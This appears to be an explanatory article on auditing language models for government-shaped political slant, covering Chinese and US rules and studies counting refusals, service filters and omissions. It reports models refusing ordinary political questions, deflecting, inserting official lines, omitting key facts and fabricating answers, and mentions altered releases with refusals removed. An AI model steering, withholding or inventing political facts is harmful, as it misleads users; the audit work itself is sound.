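# Detecting political framing and omission in language models shaped by states

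## How a model can slant a political answer without refusing it

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to look up history and follow the news, so governments care what the models write about politics. A state-shaped model is one whose political answers a government influences through law, control of the media the model learned from, or filters on the service. The plainest sign of this influence is a refusal to answer, which is easy to count. But a model can also answer every question while steering the reader toward one political account through framing, emphasis or omission. This political steering is harder to detect, because a reader who does not already know the facts sees only a fluent answer.

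Take the question "What happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989?" Here are four possible answers, all invented for illustration:

- Refusal: "I can't discuss this topic. Let's talk about something else."
- Full answer: "Chinese troops fired on demonstrators and bystanders while clearing the protests around Tiananmen Square. They killed hundreds of people, and some estimates run into the thousands. The government said it was putting down a riot."
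- Framed answer: "After weeks of turmoil in the capital, the army restored order. Soldiers came under attack and some lost their lives. Civilians also died when troops opened fire. The stability that followed allowed decades of growth."
- Answer with an omission: "Student-led protests for political reform had filled Tiananmen Square since April. That night the army moved in, and by morning the protesters had left the square."

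The framed answer reports that soldiers shot civilians, but only third, after the soldiers' own deaths and after the word "turmoil" has implied that the protesters were to blame. Framing means choosing words, context and emphasis so that one reading of the facts seems natural. Emphasis includes which fact comes first and how much detail each one gets. The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", that is, more noticeable. The passage, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reprints, lists what a frame can promote: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. The framed answer includes all four, presenting disorder as the problem, the protests as its cause, the army's action as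 right and firm government as the remedy.

Omission means leaving out a relevant fact that a stated standard says the answer should contain. The last answer leaves out the killing, though every sentence in it is accurate. Because any short answer leaves out nearly everything, an auditor has to settle the list of required facts before charging a model with omission.

Substitution replaces a sensitive subject or term with a harmless one, such as "training center" for a detention site. Deflection moves the answer to a different subject altogether. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports an example of deflection. When asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, produced one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's peaceful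 development under the leadership of the Communist Party.

These categories overlap, and framing is the most loosely defined. The AURA Lab at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville notes a long-standing complaint that scholars have defined framing in so many ways that it can cover everything and explain little. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing down, before anyone reads the answers, which words, facts or judgments will count as framing.

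### How developers make a model, and where a state can act

A chatbot is made in three stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds a very large collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next word well. If most of the text about an event presents it one way, the model will tend to present it that way too. In the second, post-training, people or other models write and rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. This stage sets the model's tone, what it declines to discuss and how it handles controversy. In the third, deployment, a company runs the model behind an app or website, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and often with filters that block certain questions or replies.

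A government can act at every stage of a model's development and deployment. By controlling the press and the web, it can slant text before any developer collects it, for example through state media that end up in training data. It can set tests that a model must pass, which developers then use post-training to meet. It can also require filters on the service.

The stage at which a model acquires a slant matters for detecting it. Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone who runs such an open-weight model on their own computers avoids the original service's filters but keeps whatever pre-training and post-training put into the parameters. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded, describes what happened after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. Outside developers released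 altered versions with the refusals removed, and assumed that this removed the state's influence. When tested, those versions still gave guided answers, so the refusals and the slant were at least partly separate.

### China's rules

China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, as quoted by CEIAS, require providers to "uphold core socialist values" and not to generate content that "endangers national security," "subverts state power," or "undermines national unity." Before a public launch, a provider must register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. According to Colville and colleagues, the provider hands over its rules for labelling and vetting data, its test questions and its list of sensitive keywords, and the regulator's staff reportedly run extensive tests of their own.

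The detail is in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 kinds of risky content. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, but also "harming the national image" and spreading "false and harmful information". The standard covers all three stages of a model's making:

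- For training data, providers may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter everything they do use.
- For the model, at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.
- For the service, providers must screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material.

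An appendix of reference methods adds a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which providers update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

The rules on refusal bear most directly on political steering. Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered." The appendix describes two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second must cover China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. According to CEIAS, a model may wrongly refuse at most 5% of harmless questions. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse all questions about Chinese politics. The model has to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image,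 which is close to a requirement to steer.

The rule's practical effect is less certain. CEIAS points out that companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could stay under 5% and still refuse many questions that are merely close to a sensitive subject. CSET, the American research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, also questions how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

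Colville and colleagues connect these rules to an older Party policy, the "guidance" of public opinion, which goes beyond censorship by also curating the information people do receive. They reprint sample test questions that appear to come from the regulator's standards committee. One is about how to use the internet and social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, and its risk category is incitement of separatism.

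### The American rules on federal purchases

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", they must "not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

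The order sets a condition of purchase, which is a much weaker control than China's. No company needs approval to offer a model to the American public, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the only dogma it names is one the administration opposes, and its examples include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", so the government has taken a political position in defining neutrality. A company that sells the same model to agencies and to everyone else could carry that position over to the public, though the order does not require this.

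The White House budget office (OMB) implemented the order through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing procedures. The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies may ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests. They may also ask what it changed in a model to comply with another government's regulations, which is directly relevant to models shaped by states. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

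In October 2026 two agencies implemented the policy differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers, and that the government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon kept the original language. Its 20 October memo says compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and provides contract templates for the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues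 guidance on AI procurements*).

### Slant, state influence and intent

If a model gives the framed answer about Beijing, that shows slant, because the answer favours one account by a stated standard. State influence is a stronger claim, that a government caused the slant. Intent is a stronger claim still, that an official or developer wanted the model to answer this way.

Slant has many ordinary causes. The text available on a subject may be scarce or one-sided, especially in one language. A company may prefer bland answers on any controversial topic, whatever the country. The model may also be wrong, or give a different answer on the next try.

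The CEIAS experiment put the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models. Some of the deflected answers about countries far from China contained set phrases of Chinese diplomacy, such as "community with a shared future for mankind". Ordinary error is unlikely to produce such phrases, and the official narrative is their obvious source, but the experiment does not show how that narrative entered the answers. All four developers work under the same Chinese rules, yet in English Kimi failed on 69% of the questions about political opposition and DeepSeek on 19%, while Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM generally deflected much less than either. The rules alone therefore do not determine how a model answers. CEIAS suggests that the models differ in their system prompts, post-training or training data, but cannot tell which. It also queried them through OpenRouter, which passes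 questions to various hosting companies that may add their own prompts or run altered versions of the models.

Intent is even harder to infer from an answer. The Chinese standard is good evidence of what the regulator wants in general, but it does not show that anyone chose a particular sentence. A developer who trains a model on state-controlled press can produce a slanted model without meaning to, in which case any intent lies with whoever controls the press. The American order raises the same difficulty because it forbids judgments that developers encode "intentionally", but a test of outputs can measure only the judgments, not the intent behind them.

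### The tools of an audit

A matched control is a question as similar as possible to the sensitive one but without the political sensitivity being tested. For the Beijing question, the control might be about Gwangju, where South Korean troops killed protesters in May 1980. If a model reports the deaths in Gwangju but leaves out those in Beijing, a general reluctance to describe violence cannot explain the omission.

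Most experiments produce more answers than people can read, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores the answers against written criteria. CEIAS had Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, grade each answer from 0 (on topic, with no needless mention of China) to 3 (the country in question barely appears and the text resembles official rhetoric). A judge can also be slanted, so careful studies compare its scores with human readers' scores.

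That comparison needs a measure of agreement between raters, and raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters each call 10% of answers slanted and agree on 90% of all answers. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, accounts for this by dividing the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

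An odds ratio is the odds of something in one group divided by its odds in another. The odds are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. If a model omits the key fact in 40 of 100 sensitive answers and in 10 of 100 controls, the odds of omission are 40/60 and 10/90, so the odds ratio is 6. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. It is easy to misread the 6 as meaning that omission is six times as frequent in the sensitive answers, when it is four times as frequent.

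## Counting refusals, short answers and errors on 145 questions about China

The most direct way to look for state influence is to put the same sensitive questions to many models and count how often each one fails to answer. Pan and Xu (2026) did this for nine models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They also measured how long the answers were and how many were plainly wrong, so they could detect some failures even when a model responded.

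### The questions and the models

If an auditor makes up the sensitive questions, critics can object that she picked the ones Chinese models do badly on. Pan and Xu instead drew theirs from three existing records:

- events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, which Pan had identified in earlier research with colleagues;
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022;
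- Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked one by one, before it blocked that whole edition in 2015.

Each question is "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects range from the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and the mass detentions in Xinjiang to a 2011 protest over lead poisoning in Jiangsu.

Pan and Xu marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, meaning that the government allows public discussion of the subject or has publicised its own account of it. They sorted the questions by their own judgment, then searched Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to check that it returned information on each subject. The 30 are still political, and include questions about Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

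The four Chinese models were DeepSeek, tested in 2025, and 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The five American models were Meta's Llama 2, an "uncensored" variant of it, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of these five, only GPT-4o dates from 2025. Pan and Xu asked the questions in both simplified Chinese and English, but used only Chinese with Ernie Bot. They held 100 separate conversations with each model and asked every question once per conversation, in random order. That makes 14,500 answers per model in each language, though they obtained fewer from Ernie Bot.

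### The three measures and the results

An answer counted as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". Empty replies, which were rare, also counted. Length was the number of characters the user would see. An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key components of a correct answer. For Gao Yu, for instance, these were that she is a journalist and that she was arrested.

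The refusal measure agreed with human and model raters more than 90% of the time, and the accuracy measure agreed with people 83% of the time. The 83% agreement offers limited reassurance because most models gave completely inaccurate answers only about 6% to 23% of the time. If the checked sample had a similar mix, a rater who marked no answers as completely inaccurate would have agreed with people about as often.

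The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, calculated from the regression and charts in Pan and Xu's supplement. Where they tried several temperatures (a setting that controls how much answers vary), the table shows results for the lowest temperature. They left Llama out of the accuracy test because it sometimes replied in English.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length, all answers | Length without refusals | Length without refusals, 30 less sensitive questions |
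|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 172 | 337 | 422 |
| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 22.6% | 265 | 425 | 602 |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7% | 17.7% | 180 | 246 | 321 |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 8.6% | 422 | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2 "uncensored" | 2.8% | – | 319 | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 377 | 382 | 413 |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | – | 315 | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 513 | 513 | 550 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 8.0% | 965 | 965 | 1,102 |

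ChatGLM refused less often than the other Chinese models, but still more than three times as often as any American model.

The accuracy results are more mixed. GPT-4 gave completely inaccurate answers more often than BaiChuan or ChatGLM, and only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek differed significantly from GPT-3.5. But the percentages appear to include refusals in the total, which lowers the error rates of models that refuse often. If so, BaiChuan's error rate on the questions it answered was about 21% and DeepSeek's about 36%, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

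Answer length is hard to compare across models because some are wordier than others. Pan and Xu report that Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average even with refusals excluded, but most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, and without it the two groups are close. It is more informative to compare each model's answers on the full set with its own answers on the less sensitive questions. On the full set, DeepSeek's answers were 29% shorter, Ernie Bot's 23%, BaiChuan's 20% and ChatGLM's 2%. The American models' answers were between 1% and 12% shorter. So three of the four Chinese models said noticeably less on sensitive subjects even when they did not refuse.

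### Do the less sensitive questions rule out other causes?

Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker technology, smaller budgets or customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu argue that such causes should also affect answers to the 30 less sensitive questions. However, the Chinese models refused far less on these questions, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank. Pan and Xu conclude that general differences in technology or market cannot fully explain the gap, but stress that their study does not establish that regulation caused it.

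The argument works against any cause that affects all questions alike. A weak model should do as badly on Xi Jinping as on Liu Xiaobo. It works less well against causes that affect forbidden subjects more than permitted ones, such as training data. Pan and Xu used Baidu to check the 30 subjects, so the Chinese web has plenty of text on them, whereas censors had removed much of what people wrote about the rest. A model trained mostly on that web might have no information about an obscure protest and answer "I do not know", which counts as a refusal. The state would still have influenced the answer, but no company would have decided to withhold anything. Missing training data is a poor explanation for the whole gap, though, because BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, which include the Tiananmen protests, and English-language text covers those at length.

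Commercial caution would produce the same pattern. A company that avoids all controversy would have its model answer a question about China's domestic violence law and decline one about Falun Gong, the banned religious movement. Ruling this out requires matched control questions about other countries, but all 145 questions relate to China.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such controls on newer models, using requests for help instead of questions of fact. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity. The gap in refusals between four Chinese and four American models was 18.4 percentage points larger on the political requests. But there are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them gave a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). When the researchers dropped GPT-4o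 and Gemini, the difference disappeared. With so few models, a comparison by origin can depend heavily on which ones are included.

Their other experiment compared each model's responses to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the cities and the word for the government. Each request had versions about Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, and two invented towns. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. General caution cannot explain the difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. This experiment therefore provides better evidence that China itself is the sensitive subject than the 30 less sensitive questions do, but neither test shows whether law, training data or company policy made it so.

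The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. This timing hints that the rules may have increased refusals, but Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference. With only one early model, we can't tell which explanation is right.

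### Model origin and prompt language

All the models refused more often when the question was in Chinese, as expected if slanted Chinese training text were the main cause of refusals. But the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu infer that training data cannot account for the whole gap between the two groups.

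A small difference between languages does not prove that Chinese text had a small effect, because a model can carry what it learned from that text into its English answers. The translations also differ in tone. One question refers to the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese but the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another refers to "internet commentators" in Chinese but the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post pro-government comments, in English. If blunter wording provokes more refusals, these translations raised the English rates and made the language gap look smaller than it was. Experiments with other measures have produced conflicting results on whether a model's origin or the language of the question matters more.

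### What the measures catch and what they miss

Most of these models date from 2023 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates are out of date. Some newer Chinese models rarely refuse. Researchers still use the method. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, counted refusals of requests to criticise various governments. Models from four American companies, including OpenAI and Google, refused more than twice as often when the government restricts political speech. *Model Audit*, an online comparison of models' answers in Chinese and English, detects refusals by matching set phrases, much as Pan and Xu did. It found substantial rates for both DeepSeek V4 Pro (22.5%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (23.8%), so a high refusal rate alone does not identify a state-shaped model.

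In Pan and Xu's design, the accuracy measure comes closest to detecting political steering. They found three kinds of completely inaccurate answer. Some disputed the question, such as one Chinese model's reply that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Some avoided it, as when a model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet according to law. Others were fabrications, including one that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

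But an answer fails this test only if it misses the key facts altogether. A model could write that Gao Yu is a journalist whom police rightly arrested for betraying state secrets, then add three paragraphs on the importance of national security. This long answer would contain both required facts and pass all three measures, even though it takes the government's side throughout.

Counting refusals can miss most of a model's censorship. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. Only 2.7% of R1's censored answers were refusals, and the other 97.3% were stock statements of the official line. For example, R1 answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement with a paragraph calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China. These percentages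 cover only answers already known to be censored, so they do not measure how often R1 censors. A search for "sorry" and "I cannot" would have found almost none of these answers. Pan and Xu's accuracy measure might catch many of the stock statements, provided those statements leave out the required facts.

### Blocks by the service and refusals by the model

A chatbot may decline to answer because the model learned in post-training to refuse, or because a separate filter run by the service stopped the exchange, whatever the model wrote or would have written. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found a way to tell the two apart. In March 2025 they had an automated browser type 80 sensitive questions, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, into the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek,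 Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between each company's server and the browser to compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

They found filters at three points. Some blocked the question before the model produced anything. Others stopped the exchange after the service had searched the web. The rest acted on the answer, often when it was nearly complete. In an example from slides by Ablove and colleagues, a model answered a question about mass surveillance in China by describing camera networks and the targeting of Muslims in Xinjiang. The service then hid the answer and showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

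There were 240 questions, counting each language version separately. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of them at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. DeepSeek's share, 37%, isn't directly comparable to its almost equal refusal rate in Pan and Xu's test, because the questions differ and the count of blocks excludes refusals that the model wrote itself.

Repeating a question gives some clue to where a refusal comes from. Four of the services blocked the same questions on all five tries, as a fixed filter would. Blocks on answers were erratic because the model wrote something different each time. Of 349 questions blocked this way, only 29 were blocked on every try. Refusals written by the models also varied, appearing on average in three of five tries. These kinds of refusal can look alike on screen. DeepSeek's website showed no warning when it blocked a question, so the filter could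 be detected only in the network traffic.

The learned behaviour also included slanted answers. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen why Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister. One of the five answers called it a normal rotation of officials, and the other four mentioned an affair or "lifestyle issues". The researchers present this as an anecdote because their study was about filters.

An auditor has to know whether she tested the model's learned behaviour or restrictions added by the online service, because only learned behaviour is stored in the model's parameters. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 kept its restrictions when they ran it privately. The smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, censored at most 0.3% of the same prompts. Fortune (2025) ran one of these on a laptop, and the model answered questions about Tiananmen that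 the online R1 would not. A test of "DeepSeek R1" could therefore give different results depending on whether it used the website, the full model or a distilled one.

Questions sent through a developer's API, the connection other programs use to reach a model, may still be filtered. Pan and Xu used APIs, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation lists a content filter among the reasons an answer may stop. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, sensitive questions to Qwen3 Max returned error codes that suggest a filter intercepted them before they reached the model. The clearest case is in Spörer's *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), where he asked models about companies' annual reports. The API of Kimi's developer rejected 20 questions as "high risk", including six about Nintendo, whose report contains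 nothing politically sensitive. Kimi answered all 20 when he sent the same requests through an outside company.

For an open-weight model, an auditor can separate the model's own behaviour from the service's filtering by running the model on her own computers and comparing the results with the official service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see where one ends and the other begins in a closed model. Even a service that blocks nothing can influence an answer through the web pages it gives the model to read. In the tests by Ablove and colleagues, 45% of Baidu-Chat's search links led to Baidu's own site, and 22% of Doubao's led to a news platform owned by its parent company, ByteDance.

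## Finding omissions by comparing models' accounts of political figures

An audit for omissions needs a list of required facts, and writing one by hand for thousands of subjects would take years. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) takes the list from the models' own accounts. If nearly all the accounts of a politician include a war crime the politician committed, an account without it is missing a required fact.

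Every question was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, soldiers and political scientists, all with Wikipedia articles in the six official languages of the United Nations. Most of the answers came from a dataset that Buyl and colleagues collected to study models' ideology. Of the 14 models, seven were American, three Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo), two Russian (Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT), one French and one Israeli. Two of the American models were different versions of Google's Gemini, one with its adjustable safety filters off and the other with the default filters.

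Each model answered in whichever of the six languages it supports, making 66 model-language pairs. The study collected 156,486 answers, exactly 66 for each of the 2,371 people, so each model described each person only once per language. If a model happened to omit a fact, the researchers had no second answer to check.

### Hard and soft censorship

Noels and colleagues call a refusal "hard censorship" and an omission "soft censorship". They use the word loosely, without implying that anyone intended the result. They divide refusals into three kinds:

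- In an error refusal, the service returns an error message in place of an answer.
- In a canned refusal, the same text comes back for many different people, which suggests that a filter has inserted a prewritten message.
- In a generated refusal, the model declines in its own words, presumably because of its post-training.

The researchers used a model to identify generated refusals by comparing each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary. It classed 3.3% of all answers as refusals. Another 8.8% described someone else or were otherwise unreliable, so the researchers excluded them.

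The judge made mistakes. One of the sample refusals that Noels and colleagues print is a Gemini answer distinguishing two famous people called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, which is a sensible reply to an ambiguous question. In another sample, Mistral's model declined to describe Mussolini's companion Clara Petacci, but her name was misspelled in the question. Some generated refusals stated only that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true.

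The test for omission has four steps:

1. A judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads an answer alongside one item from a list of 14 international crimes, 28 human rights and 17 UN development goals. It records whether the answer presents the person as having advanced that cause, harmed it, both or neither. Its instructions forbid it to add anything it knows about the person.
2. For each person and each item, the researchers work out what share of the valid answers give the person credit, and what share make an accusation. A point that appears in at least 80% of them becomes an expected point.
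3. They flag any model whose valid answer lacks an expected point.
4. For each model, they report how often it left out at least one expected point, among the people who had any.

Suppose ten models describe a general, and eight mention that he committed a war crime. At 80%, the war crime counts as an expected point, and the method flags the two models that omit it. If only seven mention it, the point falls below the threshold and the method flags none of the models, even though three omit it.

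### What the models refused and left out

The table shows eight of the models. The refusal rates combine all the languages each model supports. The omission figures cover accusations of crimes and are for English only, the one language that all 14 models share. They are counts calculated from the percentages that Noels and colleagues published. In English, 641 people had at least one expected accusation, including 9 born in China and 47 born in Russia.

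| Model | Refused, born in China | Refused, born in Russia | Refused, born in US | Omitted an accusation, all 641 | Omitted, 9 born in China | Omitted, 47 born in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu ERNIE | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 18% | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 8% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 9% | 0 | 7 |
| GigaChat | 15.8% | 38.1% | 16.0% | 7% | 0 | 4 |
| YandexGPT | 21.1% | 30.5% | 13.4% | 9% | 1 | 1 |
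| Gemini, default filters | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 7% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 10% | 2 | 11 |

The Russian models refused far more than any others. GigaChat declined 33.5% of questions in Russian and 7.5% in English, while YandexGPT declined 27.0% and 11.6%. Noels and colleagues infer that the two companies may tailor their restrictions to a domestic audience. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned, which fits its developers' description of the model. *GigaChat Family* (2025) states that the API version includes a "censorship filter".

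That inference is stronger for GigaChat than for YandexGPT, which refused almost as often in Spanish (26.1%) as in Russian, and almost as often about people born in Africa or in Asia outside China as about Russians. YandexGPT also avoided politically sensitive Americans. Asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search page.

DeepSeek refused 5.8% of questions about people born in China and at most 1.3% about people from any other region. More than half of those refusals were error messages, which it almost never returned for questions about anyone else. This suggests that the service has a filter, in addition to anything the model learned.

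Noels and colleagues asked Baidu's model about people chosen for their fame, and it never refused to describe someone born in China. An older version declined about a third of Pan and Xu's questions, but most of those were about subjects chosen for their sensitivity.

Gemini with default filters refused questions most often about people born in the United States and other developed countries, nearly always with an error message. The study came out before the American executive order of July 2025, so the order cannot be the cause. A company may be more cautious about politicians in its main markets. A model that refuses most often about its own country's politicians has therefore not necessarily been shaped by the state.

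Baidu's model left out an expected accusation for 18% of the 641 people, while every other model did so for between 6% and 10%. Claude is level with GPT-4o on this measure, although Noels and colleagues also single out Claude and YandexGPT for omitting a lot. Baidu's model also left out expected praise, meaning credit for fighting a crime, far more often than the others. Its rate was 22%, compared with 14% for Gemini with its filters off, 12% for Claude and 9% for GPT-4o.

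Too few Chinese figures had expected accusations to show that Baidu's model was steered to omit them, which a count of refusals would miss. Noels and colleagues highlight the model's combination of no refusals and many omissions on Chinese figures. But only 9 of the 57 people born in China had an expected accusation, so a single omission moves a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Baidu's model omitted the accusation for three of the nine, and GPT-4o for two. Baidu's model also left out accusations against 28% of the Africans and 25% of the other Asians. At the African rate, it would be expected to omit accusations against two or three of the nine Chinese figures.

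Unexpectedly, GPT-4o left out an accusation for 11 of the 47 Russian-born figures, while the Russian model YandexGPT did so for only one. This may partly be because YandexGPT refused to answer about some of them. The published percentages match the full totals (1 of 47 is 2.1%), so a refusal appears to count as no omission. If so, a model can lower its omission rate by refusing to answer about figures whose accusations it would otherwise leave out.

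### Omissions that a consensus hides

The 80% threshold can hide omissions shared by several models from one country, which is the pattern a shared censorship regime would produce. With 14 valid answers, at least 12 must make a point before it counts as expected. If all three Chinese models leave out a fact and the other 11 models include it, the share is 79%, and the test flags none of them. Only nine of the models answered in Chinese, so in that language an omission goes undetected if just two models share it. Taking the consensus only from models built in other countries would fix this.

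The panel also creates the opposite error. Nine of the 14 models come from the United States, France or Israel, and most models learn from overlapping collections of text. A judgment that is common in Western writing can therefore become an expected point even where it is open to dispute. The method then flags a Chinese or Russian model if it is the only one to leave that judgment out. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the omission rates of non-Western models, and that a consensus can reproduce blind spots that all the models share. An auditor can avoid both problems by scoring answers against a written list of facts, but this covers far fewer subjects.

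Differences in answer length also complicate the comparison. Claude, Baidu's model and YandexGPT, the three models that Noels and colleagues say often omit information, wrote the shortest answers, on average less than half as long as DeepSeek's or Qwen's. Shorter answers have room for fewer facts, and they do not adjust for length in their analysis. But length can't fully explain the omissions by Baidu's model, because Claude's answers were slightly shorter and Claude omitted accusations little more than half as often.

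An auditor cannot simply adjust for the length of replies, because brevity can itself be a sign of censorship. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive prompts in 13 languages. The replies they classed as moderated (refusals and evasive, incomplete or misleading answers) were about half as long as the rest.

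Their study also shows that results can depend heavily on which model judges the replies. When they used Gemini and ChatGPT to look for "soft moderation", which covers evasion, heavy disclaimers and missing information, each flagged about 16% of replies. A small classifier they had trained for the task flagged 54%. Two people checked more than 12,000 of its classifications and found 91% correct. The classifier may still flag too many replies, since most of its training examples of moderation were simply replies to unsafe prompts. Noels and colleagues asked their judge only whether an answer accuses someone of a named crime, which should leave less room for error. But they did not check its decisions against those of human readers, so it is unknown how many of the omissions are real.

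Grouping people by birthplace also makes the results harder to interpret politically, because those born in China include both officials and opponents of the government. Omitting an accusation against a Party leader or praise for a dissident serves the official narrative, while omitting an accusation against a dissident works against it. The published rates combine omitted accusations against both groups. To detect steering, the researchers would have to sort the people by their relation to the government and check whether the omissions favour one side.

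### Russian-built models

YandexGPT and GigaChat have changed since Noels and colleagues tested them. Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, published the best later audit of a Russian-built model in January 2026. For *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) put seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine to Yandex's assistant Alice, DeepSeek and four American chatbots. Each question was about a claim the Kremlin promotes, such as that Ukraine staged the killing of civilians in Bucha in 2022. He asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica.

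In *Russia's war in Ukraine*, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports that Alice answered all seven questions in Russian and endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of them. In English, it refused to answer six of the seven. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion.

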